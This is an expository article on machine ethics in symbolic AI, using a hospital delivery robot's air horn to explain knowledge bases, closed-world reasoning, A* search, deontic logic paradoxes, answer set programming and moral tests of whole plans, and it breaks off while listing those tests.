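# Moral constraints in knowledge bases and state-space search

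## Knowledge bases, state spaces and moral constraints

Knowledge bases and state-space search are two of the oldest techniques in artificial intelligence. A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a program derives further statements. In state-space search, a program looks for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It starts from a description of the present situation and works out what each available action would change, continuing until it finds such a sequence. A moral constraint is a condition that designers impose on actions, situations or whole plans for moral reasons. Work on such constraints belongs to machine ethics, which *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) describes as the study of how autonomous systems can achieve ethical behaviour.

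*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that contains most of the difficulties. A hospital robot carries blood between storage areas and sometimes to surgery. When a person stands in its way, the robot can ask them to move and then wait, or it can sound a loud air horn. Asking takes time, while the horn annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre.

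### Facts, rules and what follows from them

In the slides to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) build a knowledge base from atomic facts, which are plain assertions, and rules, each of which has a head and a body. A rule asserts its head whenever everything in its body holds. For the hospital robot, a very small knowledge base might look like this, with the arrow read as "if":

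```
person_ahead.
blocked   ← person_ahead.
theatre   ← corridor_3.
horn_safe ← not theatre.
```

The first line is a fact and the other three are rules. A program can work forwards from the facts: it finds a rule whose body it has already established, adds the head to its conclusions, and repeats until it can add nothing new. Here it gets from *person_ahead* to *blocked*. It can also work backwards from a query, a statement someone wants checked, by finding a rule with that statement as its head and trying to prove each part of the body. Either way the program only manipulates symbols, and nothing in the four lines above connects *theatre* to a room with surgeons in it. The user can interpret the answer because they know what the symbols mean, as the textbook's section *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* points out.

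The last rule needs something more, because no line asserts that the robot is away from the theatre. The program can still reach *horn_safe* if it treats whatever it cannot derive as false. The textbook calls this the complete knowledge assumption, in a section of that name, *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*; the more common name is the closed-world assumption. No fact or rule concludes *corridor_3*, so *corridor_3* is false. The only rule for *theatre* depends on *corridor_3*, so *theatre* is false too, and *horn_safe* follows. Put exactly, if the rules for a statement *a* have the bodies *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the assumption turns them into an equivalence:

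*a* ↔ *b*₁ ∨ … ∨ *b*ₙ

So *a* holds if and only if at least one of the bodies holds, and a statement with no rules and no fact behind it is false.

The assumption saves a lot of writing. In the textbook's example, a user describes an electrical system by listing only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that have failed, and the program fills in the rest. But new knowledge can remove a conclusion reached this way, so logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. If the fact *corridor_3* is added to the robot's knowledge base, the program derives *theatre* and no longer derives *horn_safe*. The assumption also allows defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule applies.

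The closed-world assumption is morally dangerous because it treats missing facts as false. If someone forgot to enter the corridor on the robot's map, the program concludes that the horn is safe. Under the open-world assumption, missing information supports no conclusion, so *horn_safe* would stay unproved. A designer can get much of this caution in a closed world by rewriting the rule so that *horn_safe* requires a positive fact, such as *clear_of_theatre*. The gap in the map then prevents the program from concluding that the horn is safe.

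Negation can also be circular. The rule "*a* if not *a*" contradicts itself under the closed-world reading, and the pair "*a* if not *b*" and "*b* if not *a*" leaves open which of the two is true. Answer set programming, a style of logic programming often used in machine ethics, allows such rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, explain that an answer set program may have several answer sets, each a possible solution, or none. The circular pair has two, one containing *a* and the other *b*.

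### States, actions and plans

A state is a complete description of the situation in the terms the system uses. The model by Grandi and colleagues has six facts: *blocked*, *theatre* (the robot is near the operating theatre), *destination* (it has arrived), *delayed*, *annoyed* and *dangerous*. A state lists the facts that are true, and any fact not listed is false. The robot has three actions of interest.

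| Action | What becomes true | What becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| *ask* | *delayed* | *blocked* |
| *horn* | *annoyed*; also *dangerous*, if *theatre* holds | *blocked* |
| *move* | *destination*, if *blocked* does not hold | nothing |

These entries are the effects of the actions, and anything an action does not affect stays as it was. Many planning systems also give each action a precondition, which must hold for the agent to carry it out. In the example from the textbook's section *6.1 Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a robot cannot pick up an object that it is not near. Grandi and colleagues attach their conditions to the effects instead, so their robot can execute *move* with a person in front of it, but it does not reach its destination.

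A goal is a condition that the robot should bring about, here *destination*, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads to it from the initial state. Far from the theatre, with a person in the way, the plan *ask, move* runs through the states {*blocked*}, {*delayed*}, {*delayed, destination*}, and the plan *horn, move* runs through {*blocked*}, {*annoyed*}, {*annoyed, destination*}. Near the theatre, the first step of *horn, move* makes *dangerous* true, and it stays true to the end because no action in the table makes it false.

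This way of planning makes strong assumptions, which Poole and Mackworth (2010) list in lecture slides: each action has one certain outcome, nothing outside the robot's control changes the world, the robot knows which state it is in, and time advances in separate steps. The first two can fail in a real corridor, where the person may not hear the request or a second person may walk up.

### Searching for a plan

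The state space consists of all the states and the actions that lead from one to another. Six facts allow 64 states and thirty allow more than a billion, so listing them all is usually impractical, and a program has to build the part it needs as it searches.

It does so by expanding nodes. A node is a state together with the path that led to it, and expanding it means applying every available action and adding the results to a waiting list, the frontier. What distinguishes one search method from another is mainly the choice of the next node to expand. A\*, which Weld and Fox credit in their course slides to Hart, Nilsson and Raphael in 1968, chooses the node with the lowest value of

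*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the path cost, the sum of the costs of the actions so far, and *h*(*n*) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost still to come.

Suppose that *horn* and *move* cost 1 each and that *ask*, because of the wait, costs 3. For the heuristic, take 2 when *blocked* holds (the robot must clear the way and then move), 1 when the way is clear, and 0 at the destination. Expanding the initial state {*blocked*} gives three nodes:

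| Action | State reached | *g* | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *horn* | {*annoyed*} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *move* | {*blocked*}, unchanged | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *ask* | {*delayed*} | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A\* expands the *horn* node because it has the lowest *f*. From there, *move* reaches the goal at a total cost of 2. No other node has a lower *f*, so the search returns *horn, move* without expanding the node reached by asking.

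The textbook's section *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* proves that this shortcut is sound if the number of actions in any state has an upper limit, every action costs more than some fixed positive amount, and the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. In outline, *f* never rises above the lowest-cost plan's total cost along that plan, whereas a higher-cost complete plan has an *f* equal to its own cost. A\* always takes the lowest *f*, so it finishes the lowest-cost plan first.

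A\* minimises only the costs that somebody has specified. If the same robot is next to the operating theatre, A\* still returns *horn, move*. This plan passes through a state that contains *dangerous*, but that fact has no assigned cost and no rule forbids it.

### Where a moral constraint can attach

One remedy is a constraint on an action, which forbids the robot to sound the horn near the theatre. A program can check this constraint using only the current state and the action it is considering. Another remedy is a constraint on states, which rules out any state containing *dangerous*. In the hospital model the two constraints exclude exactly the same plans, but only because the modellers added the fact *dangerous* to keep track of what the robot has done. If the robot acquired a siren that was just as bad for the surgeons, only the constraint on states would rule out using it, and only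 if someone had listed *dangerous* among the siren's effects.

Some conditions concern the order of events. Suppose the hospital wants the robot never to sound the horn before it has asked. The sequences *ask, horn* and *horn, ask* both end in a state where *delayed* and *annoyed* hold, so a test of the final state cannot distinguish them, and the constraint must apply to the whole plan. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that, in cold weather, must close external doors immediately after opening them, although an open door is not itself a violation. They write such conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about a sequence of states, such as "never *p*" or "eventually *p*", and they rank the resulting values by priority. A modeller can often convert a constraint on order into one on states by adding a fact that records the relevant history, but this enlarges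 the state space.

Constraints differ in how firmly they bind as well as in what they apply to. A hard constraint excludes anything that violates it. In answer set programming, it is a rule with an empty head, which Dyoub and colleagues define as a statement that the parts of the body cannot all be true in any answer set. For example, a constraint with *horn* and *theatre* as its body excludes every solution that combines the two. A penalty adds a cost for a violation, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.

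A penalty and a hard constraint can lead to different plans. If sounding the horn near the theatre carries a penalty of 5, the plan *horn, move* costs 7 and *ask, move* costs 4, so the robot asks. If the delivery then becomes urgent, so that waiting costs 8 instead of 3, *ask, move* costs 9 and the robot sounds its horn beside the operating theatre. That may be right if the patient will die without the blood. But a designer who sets a penalty has decided how much delay outweighs the danger, and should be able to defend the number. Under a hard constraint, the robot asks however urgent the delivery is. If the person in the corridor cannot move, the robot then has no plan, and somebody must have decided beforehand what it does.

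### Uncertain outcomes and learned functions

A Markov decision process models actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and the chosen action, and a reward, which is a number attached to each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A solution is a policy, a function that picks an action in each state to maximize the expected total reward, often with later rewards counted for less. Suppose the person steps aside for only four requests in five. The fixed plan *ask, move* then fails one time in five, whereas a policy that asks whenever *blocked* holds, and otherwise moves, will keep asking until the way is clear. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its policy by trying actions and using the rewards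 it receives.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. In a robot, a network can serve as the policy, or it can turn a camera image into a fact such as *blocked*. No single weight corresponds to a rule against sounding the horn, so an ethicist cannot read and correct that rule directly.

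### A short history

In 2005 Allen, Smit and Wallach divided work on machine ethics into top-down approaches, which start from stated principles, bottom-up approaches, which learn from examples, and hybrids. The same year Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented two programs. Jeremy added up the pleasure and displeasure each action would cause and recommended the action with the best balance. W.D. weighed several duties against one another, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that any duty may have to give way to another. Dyoub and colleagues trace the development from these programs to MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medication. Both used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Others encoded principles directly. Ganascia put Kant's categorical imperative into answer set programming, and *Computational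 Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists work on the British Highway Code, the Rules of the Air and, in Arkin's governor for armed robots, the laws of war. The field was small, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 49 papers, describing 48 machines, that met its criteria.

Work on learned moral judgement goes back almost as far. In 2006 Guarini trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or not, without giving it any principle. The Moral Machine website later collected over 40 million decisions about unavoidable car accidents, and in 2021 the language model Delphi offered verdicts on almost any everyday situation. Reinforcement learning came late enough that reviews of the work before 2020 tend to leave it out, according to Vishwanath and colleagues. Researchers still mostly keep the two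 traditions separate. Among the papers that Zhong and colleagues survey, about 70% of those that draw on rules or consequences work top-down, and about 80% of those that draw on datasets or examples work bottom-up. Nearly half of the top-down papers report no evaluation, which makes it hard to tell how well their rules would work outside their own examples. The survey does not claim to be exhaustive, and sorting the papers takes judgement. MedEthEx, for example, counts as a hybrid because it starts with stated duties and learns how to weigh them against each other. Zhong and colleagues want more hybrids, with explicit principles as the foundation and data as a supplement or last resort, because rules are easier to explain and learned models cope better with situations nobody foresaw.

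## Writing moral rules that depend on context

Explicit moral rules usually need exceptions, and some exceptions need exceptions of their own. A hospital might give its delivery robot these four rules about the air horn:

1. The robot must not sound the horn.
2. In an emergency it may sound the horn. This rule overrides rule 1.
3. Near the operating theatre it must not sound the horn. This rule overrides rule 2.
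4. If it sounds the horn near the theatre anyway, it must alert the staff.

Each of these is a norm, a rule that makes something obligatory, permitted or prohibited under stated conditions. Rule 4 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which specifies what the robot must do once it has broken another norm. A new porter would follow the list without trouble, but a program can follow it only if the modeller writes it in a form that lets one rule override another and lets the robot break a rule without making the whole set contradictory.

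### Where plain if-then rules break

Suppose the modeller writes rules 1 and 2 in classical logic, as "the horn is prohibited" and "if there is an emergency, the horn is permitted". Permitted means not prohibited, so in an emergency the program derives both that the horn is prohibited and that it is not. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the program could derive any verdict.

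The obvious repair is to add the exception to the condition, so that the horn is prohibited if there is no emergency. Because of rule 3, the modeller must then also edit the permission to exclude the theatre, and each later exception (a fire, a ward at night) requires revising every rule it affects. The repaired rule also prohibits the horn only if the program can prove that there is no emergency. If nothing is recorded about emergencies, the program cannot derive that the robot must keep silent.

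### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's four sentences

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation. It writes O *p* for "it ought to be the case that *p*" and defines the other notions from it: *p* is permitted if ¬O¬*p*, and prohibited if O¬*p*. In the best-known system, standard deontic logic, O *p* is true when *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning every situation in which all the norms are respected. Two of its axioms matter here:

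K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*)

D: O *p* → ¬O¬*p*

K carries obligations along implications, and D rules out conflicting obligations.

Standard deontic logic is enough to compare codes of conduct that everybody obeys. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) modelled two hospital robots, one that could end a patient's life support and one that could delay pain medication. They wrote four candidate codes in this logic and used a theorem prover to check which guaranteed the best outcome. The prover took about 2.6 seconds to confirm that the code forbidding both actions did.

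The trouble starts when somebody breaks a norm. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a set of four sentences that has troubled deontic logicians ever since. With *g* for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming", they are:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go. | O *g* |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. | O(*g* → *t*) |
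| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. | ¬*g* → O¬*t* |
| He does not go. | ¬*g* |

By K, the first two formulas imply O *t*, and the last two directly imply O¬*t*. Under D, Jones cannot have both obligations, so the set is contradictory, even though the situation is ordinary and none of the sentences seems to follow from the others.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the same derivation with a broken promise, then explains what is wrong with the quick repairs. Rewriting the second sentence as *g* → O *t* removes the contradiction, but the new formula follows from ¬*g* alone, since an implication with a false condition is automatically true. ¬*g* would equally imply that if Jones goes, he ought to burn down his neighbours' house. Rewriting the third sentence as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) fails in a similar way, because that formula follows from O *g*.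 Dropping D leaves Jones with both obligations, and in the standard family of deontic logics a single conflict of this kind makes everything obligatory.

The underlying fault is that O depends only on ideal worlds. Jones goes in all of them, so they contain no information about what he should do after deciding to stay at home. The logicians Carmo and Jones therefore separate ideal obligations from actual ones, which depend on what the agent has already decided. The promiser has an ideal obligation to keep the promise and not apologise, but after deciding to break it, they have an actual obligation to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation is supposed to guide action. The distinction is at least useful for a robot, because its planner can act on the actual obligation while its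 auditors use the ideal one to record a violation.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead accepts a derived obligation only if it is consistent with the facts. Once Jones has stayed at home, the duty to go is no longer accepted, which removes the conflict. One can still derive the duty by setting that fact aside.

Standard deontic logic also derives obligations it shouldn't when nobody has done anything wrong. In Ross's paradox, if Jones ought to post a letter, the logic implies that he ought to post it or burn it, because posting it makes "post or burn" true. A planner that looked for the easiest way to satisfy each derived obligation might burn the letter.

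Treating a contrary-to-duty norm as an exception is a mistake, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) shows with a puzzle about holiday cottages. There must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The seaside rule is a true exception, and it also cancels the requirement that the fence be white. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty norm, so a white fence inland is still a violation, though a lesser one. If the hospital's modeller rewrote rule 4 as "the robot may sound the horn near the theatre if it alerts the staff", a planner could choose the horn to save time and commit no violation as long as the robot also phoned the staff.

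### Defeasible rules with priorities

Rules 1 to 3 are defeasible, so a defeasible logic can express them almost unchanged, together with the two priorities. To decide whether the horn is prohibited, the program collects every rule whose condition holds. It accepts a conclusion if at least one of these rules supports it and each one that opposes it has lower priority than one of the supporting rules.

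In an ordinary corridor, only rule 1 applies, so the horn is prohibited. In an emergency, rules 1 and 2 both apply, and rule 2 is stronger, so the robot may sound the horn. In an emergency near the theatre, all three rules apply. Only rule 2 permits the horn, and rule 3 overrides it, so the horn remains prohibited. If the robot sounds the horn anyway, rule 4 applies, and no other rule conflicts with it.

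| Situation | Rules that apply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | 1 | Horn prohibited |
| Emergency | 1, 2 | Horn permitted |
| Emergency near the theatre | 1, 2, 3 | Horn prohibited |
| The same, after the robot has sounded the horn | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Horn prohibited; robot must alert staff |

Rules 1 and 3 agree, so the modeller never has to rank one against the other. But if the modeller forgets to rank rule 3 above rule 2, those two rules block each other near the theatre, and the program derives neither a prohibition nor a permission. If the planner treats whatever is not prohibited as allowed, it will sound the horn.

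### The same rules in answer set programming

Answer set programming has no built-in priorities between rules of this kind, but a modeller can express them with *not*, which holds when the program fails to derive something:

```
prohibited(horn)  ← not overridden(1).
permitted(horn)   ← emergency, not overridden(2).
prohibited(horn)  ← theatre.
obligatory(alert) ← theatre, sounded(horn).
overridden(1)     ← emergency, not overridden(2).
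overridden(2)     ← theatre.
```

The first four lines are the hospital's rules and the last two are the priorities. Given the facts *emergency* and *theatre*, the last line produces *overridden(2)*. This blocks both the permission and *overridden(1)*, so rule 1 applies again, along with rule 3. A further exception to rule 2 would need only one more line with *overridden(2)* as its head.

If we delete the fact *theatre*, as if nobody had recorded the corridor on the map, and leave the robot where it is, the program cannot derive *overridden(2)*. It therefore derives *permitted(horn)* and *overridden(1)*, and both prohibitions disappear. Rule 4, the safeguard for when the robot sounds the horn despite a prohibition, also depends on *theatre*, so if the robot sounds the horn beside the surgeons, the program derives no requirement to alert anyone.

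A missing *emergency* fact has the opposite effect and keeps the robot silent. So before relying on the closed-world assumption, a modeller should check whether each fact's absence would make the verdict more permissive or stricter.

Where it would loosen the verdict, the program can demand evidence. Answer set programming has a second, strong negation, written −*p*, which holds only if some fact or rule establishes that *p* is false. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, combine the two kinds of negation to express degrees of knowledge:

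| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | *p* is established |
| −*p* | *p* is established to be false |
| *not* −*p* | *p* may be true |
| *not p* and *not* −*p* | nothing is known either way |

If the last line of the horn program becomes *overridden(2) ← not −theatre*, the emergency permission holds only where the robot has positive evidence that the theatre is elsewhere. But the robot is then forbidden to use its horn in an unmapped corridor, even if it is far from any surgeon and a patient is dying. The same change to rule 4 does much less harm, since an unnecessary alert wastes a minute of somebody's time. The choice of default is a moral decision, and it can differ from rule to rule.

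### Weak constraints

Deriving *prohibited(horn)* does not stop the robot from sounding the horn. Gupta and colleagues enforce norms with hard constraints, turning an obligation to bring about *p* into a constraint that rejects any answer set in which the program cannot derive *p*. For a conditional obligation, they check the condition in the present world and the obligation in the worlds accessible from it, and they report that their representation resolves the old paradoxes. This separation matters for rule 4. If a modeller puts everything into one world, including a record that the robot has already sounded the horn near the theatre, a hard constraint against sounding it there leaves the program with no answer set, so the program cannot derive the duty to alert the staff.

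Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints instead. A weak constraint does not exclude an answer set that violates it but charges a weight, and each constraint also has a level. The solver, the program that computes the answer sets, first minimises the total weight at the highest level, and looks at the next level only to break ties. In words, with the weight and level in brackets, the horn rules become penalties for these combinations:

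```
no prohibition on the horn, and no emergency          [1 : 2]
no prohibition on the horn, and theatre               [1 : 3]
horn sounded, and theatre, and no duty to alert       [1 : 2]
```

The solver starts by guessing which actions are obligatory, prohibited or done. It rejects guesses in which the robot does something prohibited or fails to do something obligatory, and it adds a small penalty at level 1 for each obligation or prohibition to avoid unnecessary ones. In an emergency away from the theatre, none of the three penalties can arise, so the answer set with the lowest penalty has no prohibition.

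Now suppose there is an emergency near the theatre and the robot has already sounded the horn. No answer set can contain the prohibition, because the robot has done what it forbids, so every answer set receives a penalty of 1 at level 3. Those without a duty to alert receive another penalty of 1 at level 2, so the best answer set includes the duty. The program still has an answer despite the violation. Anyone checking whether the robot broke a rule has to look at the penalties, because the answer set no longer lists the prohibition.

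To assign levels, the modeller states which obligation matters more in each conflict. Hatschka and colleagues put the obligations that outrank no others at level 2, set those aside, put the ones that outrank none of the rest at level 3, and so on. If three lesser obligations together matter as much as one greater one, all four share a level, with weights such as 1, 1, 1 and 3. The method does not help decide what matters more, which is a question about ranking values.

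These programs can grow quickly. When Hatschka and colleagues applied their method to the video game Pac-Man, they had to write the norm "do not eat ghosts" as a set of forbidden moves for each relative position of Pac-Man and a vulnerable ghost. They add that some norms require an agent to maintain a condition, as in "see to it that the child stays dry". Not splashing the child is not enough to satisfy this norm, because the agent may also have to keep the child indoors when it is about to rain.

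### Deriving the moral label

The horn rules depend on somebody having already decided that the horn is bad near surgeons. Much early work built in harder judgements in the same way. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticise a program that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote for the trolley problem, in which an agent can save five people from a runaway train, but doing so kills one other person. One of the program's rules labels the death an intentional killing if the agent pushes a bystander in front of the train, and another labels it unintentional if the agent diverts the train onto a side track. So the programmer has answered the moral question in advance, and each new variant of the story needs a new program.

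Their alternative is based on the event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986 for reasoning about the effects of events. A fluent is a fact that can change over time. Events initiate and terminate fluents, and an ordinary fluent, once true, stays true until an event terminates it. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold, without anyone acting. Their version treats a fluent as false whenever the program cannot show that it holds, so it still has the problem of the missing map entry.

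In Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, the same team divide moral judgement among four linked models. The hospital corridor shows what each contributes:

- The action model simulates what happens. Sounding the horn initiates *noise*, and *noise* together with *theatre* sets off the automatic event *surgeon startled*.
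- The causal model records which events are consequences of which. A fluent is a consequence of an event that initiates it, and an event is a consequence of its preconditions, so the chain runs from the horn through the noise to the surgeon.
- The model of the good says what is valuable. It might mark *surgeon startled* as bad because it threatens a patient's safety.
- The model of the right turns the causal record, and usually the valuation too, into a verdict, for example that an action is impermissible if all its morally relevant consequences are bad.

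Nobody has written that the horn is bad, and a siren that also initiates *noise* needs no new moral rule.

The division also lets a modeller replace one model and see how the verdicts change. In the team's example, a doctor has three experimental treatments, each for a group of 100 patients. If the model of the good is based on the value of helpfulness, cures count for a treatment and deaths count against it. If it is based on the right to life, every patient the treatment does not kill counts in its favour, including those it leaves unchanged. With one point per patient, the totals are as follows.

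| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Total by helpfulness | Total by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A utilitarian model of the right, which permits only the action with the best total, chooses Gamma in the first case and Alpha in the second, even though the facts and the theory of right action are the same in both. The paper's stated aim is to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, but this example suggests that part of the burden only moves to a different file, since someone still has to decide whether an uncured survivor counts as a benefit.

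*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) points out another gap in the framework. The framework evaluates an action under one theory at a time, so when the theories disagree, the agent is left with conflicting verdicts without a final decision. One of these theories, the doctrine of double effect, is also a test for whole plans.

### A newer case: lying

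*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work from physical actions to assertions. Its example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Falangists interrogate Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house and sends them to the cemetery instead, but Ramon is at the cemetery, and they kill him.

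The program needs two sets of facts to describe what Pablo did, one about the world and one about what Pablo believes. It classifies an assertion as dishonest if the speaker does not believe it, and as false if it does not match the facts about the world. Pablo's answer is dishonest but true, which Icard and colleagues call an erroneous lie.

Whether Pablo may lie depends on context, which the program expresses with explicit exceptions instead of priorities. An action is impermissible if it violates a principle and no exception applies. In one version, the duty of honesty has an exception for questioners with murderous intent, following Benjamin Constant, who argued against Kant that such people have no right to the truth. In another, the exception applies if the truth would lead to worse consequences than the lie. Pablo may lie under either version. Icard and colleagues then replace the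 Falangists with a friend who has a private motive to kill Ramon but is not a murderer by nature. They delete the fact *murderer* and change no rules. Constant's exception no longer applies, so the lie becomes impermissible in the first version but remains permissible in the second.

The closed-world assumption causes a problem here too, as the paper acknowledges. If a speaker's beliefs do not support a statement, the model assumes the speaker believes it is false. It therefore counts a man as lying if he names a street at random, with no idea whether it is right. The model also does not represent an intention to deceive, so it would count a slip of the tongue as a lie.

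### What counts as what

The definition of an erroneous lie prohibits nothing. It says which facts count as a lie, and other rules then say what follows. Most moral codes depend on such definitions, because their norms use words like "consent", "emergency" and "harm" that no sensor or database reports directly. For consent to an operation, a first attempt might be:

```
consent ← signed(form), informed, competent, not pressured.
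```

Keeping the definition of consent separate from the norm "do not operate without consent" lets the hospital accept a nod as consent to a blood-pressure reading and require a signature for surgery without changing the norm. But editing the definition also changes what the norm permits, so a reviewer has to read both. The last condition also repeats an old mistake, because the program concludes that there was no pressure on the patient if nobody has recorded any.

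Vague terms are harder to encode. The horn rules use *theatre* for "near the theatre", and some rule must define how near that is. With a threshold of 20 metres, the robot may sound its horn at 21 metres but not at 19, though the surgeons would hear no difference and an open door would matter more than those two metres. A modeller can increase the threshold, but that makes the rule stricter than the hospital intended. Alternatively, the modeller can define what is clearly near and what is clearly not, use strong negation to leave the cases in between unknown, and have the robot ask a person about those. This is usually better when there is time to ask, but in an emergency there may not be.

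Professional codes of ethics are even vaguer. Dyoub and colleagues wanted a customer-service chatbot to follow its company's code, but found that terms such as honesty, empathy and confidentiality mean different things in different situations, and that no intermediate rules connect them to cases.

An ontology, a structured vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, can supply some of the missing structure. Aijaz (2024), in *Bridging Ethics and AI*, built one for applied ethics, with a module for ethical concepts and another for the context of an event. Rules over the ontology mark an action as leaning towards right, wrong or grey. For dilemmas, she also proposes comparing the case with earlier ones. If prescribing an addictive painkiller was judged unethical in six of the ten most similar cases in a collection of 10,000, the system would reach a similar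 verdict. The cases come from Reddit, and she measures similarity by comparing their texts. Two descriptions can share nearly all their words but differ in the one fact that matters morally, such as whether the patient is dying.

### Rules from experts and rules from cases

Experts who write the rules need to know the domain and foresee its exceptions. Their rules are easy to inspect and need no data, but they fail when the experts miss an exception, forget a priority, or write a definition that does not fit the next case. Dyoub and colleagues think it is impossible for experts to write intermediate rules for every situation a chatbot might meet. Language models can now draft such rules too, but someone still has to check the drafts.

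Inductive logic programming instead starts from positive and negative examples and background knowledge, and searches for rules that, together with that knowledge, entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The modeller keeps the search manageable by listing the terms that may appear in a rule. Unlike most statistical learning, the method can work with few examples. MedEthEx, the adviser on medical dilemmas, dealt with a type of dilemma that has 18 possible combinations of three duties, and Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that four training cases were enough to produce a principle covering the rest. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson describe a system of the same name that obtains cases through a dialogue with ethicists and generalises them into a principle for a given domain. In one test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about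 88%.

The chatbot of Dyoub and colleagues learns this way. A trainer first gives it an answer that promotes a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence, and labels the answer unethical. The program forms the rule that every answer is unethical. The trainer then labels a second answer, which includes evidence, as acceptable, and the program narrows its rule to answers without supporting evidence. The third answer plays on the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical. The fourth also plays on emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer labels it acceptable. The program then has two rules, one against unsupported claims and one against spreading false beliefs.

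Neither rule mentions emotions, although the paper introduces the example by saying that it is unethical to manipulate customers by stirring up fear or sadness. One label was enough to leave that concern out of the rules. If two trainers had given opposite labels to cases with identical descriptions, no rule could have fitted both. If the list of permitted terms had not included false beliefs, the program could not have found the second rule, however many examples it had.

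The horn rules show the most dangerous gap. If the program is given one case of the horn in an ordinary corridor, labelled wrong, and one in an emergency, labelled acceptable, it can learn that an emergency permits the horn, which fits both cases. It would add an exception for the theatre only if it were also given a case of an emergency near the theatre, labelled wrong. Such cases are rare, and hospitals will not stage them to collect data.

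Dyoub and colleagues combine the two methods in a chatbot that starts with a few written rules, such as one against giving customers incorrect information, and adds learned rules as cases arrive. Because the learned rules are readable, an expert can check each one before it enters the knowledge base and test it on situations missing from the records.

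## Choosing the moral test a plan must pass

The horn rules apply to one action at a time, but a planner produces sequences of actions, and a sequence can be better or worse than its steps seem when judged separately. Suppose the robot must switch off a patient's drip before it can fit a full bag. Switching off the drip leaves the patient worse off for a moment, so a robot that judged each step by its immediate result would never change the bag. Judging steps separately can also allow a harmful plan. Locking one of a ward's two fire exits does little harm while the other is clear, and parking a bed in front of the other does little harm while the first is unlocked, but a plan that does both could trap everyone inside.

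In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel turn six moral principles into tests of whole plans. The principles give different results even in simple cases, and some take far longer to check than others.

### The lever and the footbridge as planning problems

Their examples are the two familiar versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people kills one. In the lever case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track where the one person is. In the footbridge case, the agent can save the five only by pushing a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

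The trolley moves by itself, so the model includes events that occur at fixed times without anyone acting. In the lever case, the trolley runs onto whichever track the lever selects at time 1 and hits the people there at time 2. The modeller also gives every action and fact a moral label, which here is a negative number for bad, zero for neutral and a positive number for good. The value of a plan is the sum of the labels of the facts that hold in its final state, where each survivor counts as +1 and each death as −1.

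| Case | Plan | Final state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | pull | five alive, one dead | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Lever | do nothing | five dead, one alive | −5 + 1 = −4 |
| Footbridge | push | five alive, one dead | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Footbridge | do nothing | five dead, one alive | −5 + 1 = −4 |

The two cases are identical if judged only by their outcomes. The actions also have labels, 0 for pulling the lever and −1 for pushing the man, but the sum does not include them.

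### Six tests

The tests below apply to a plan with actions *a*₀ to *a*ₙ₋₁ and final state *s*ₙ, where *u* denotes the labels and their sums.

- Deontology permits the plan if none of its actions is bad in itself: *u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action *a*ᵢ.
- Utilitarianism permits it if the agent could not have reached a better state: *u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every reachable state *s*′.
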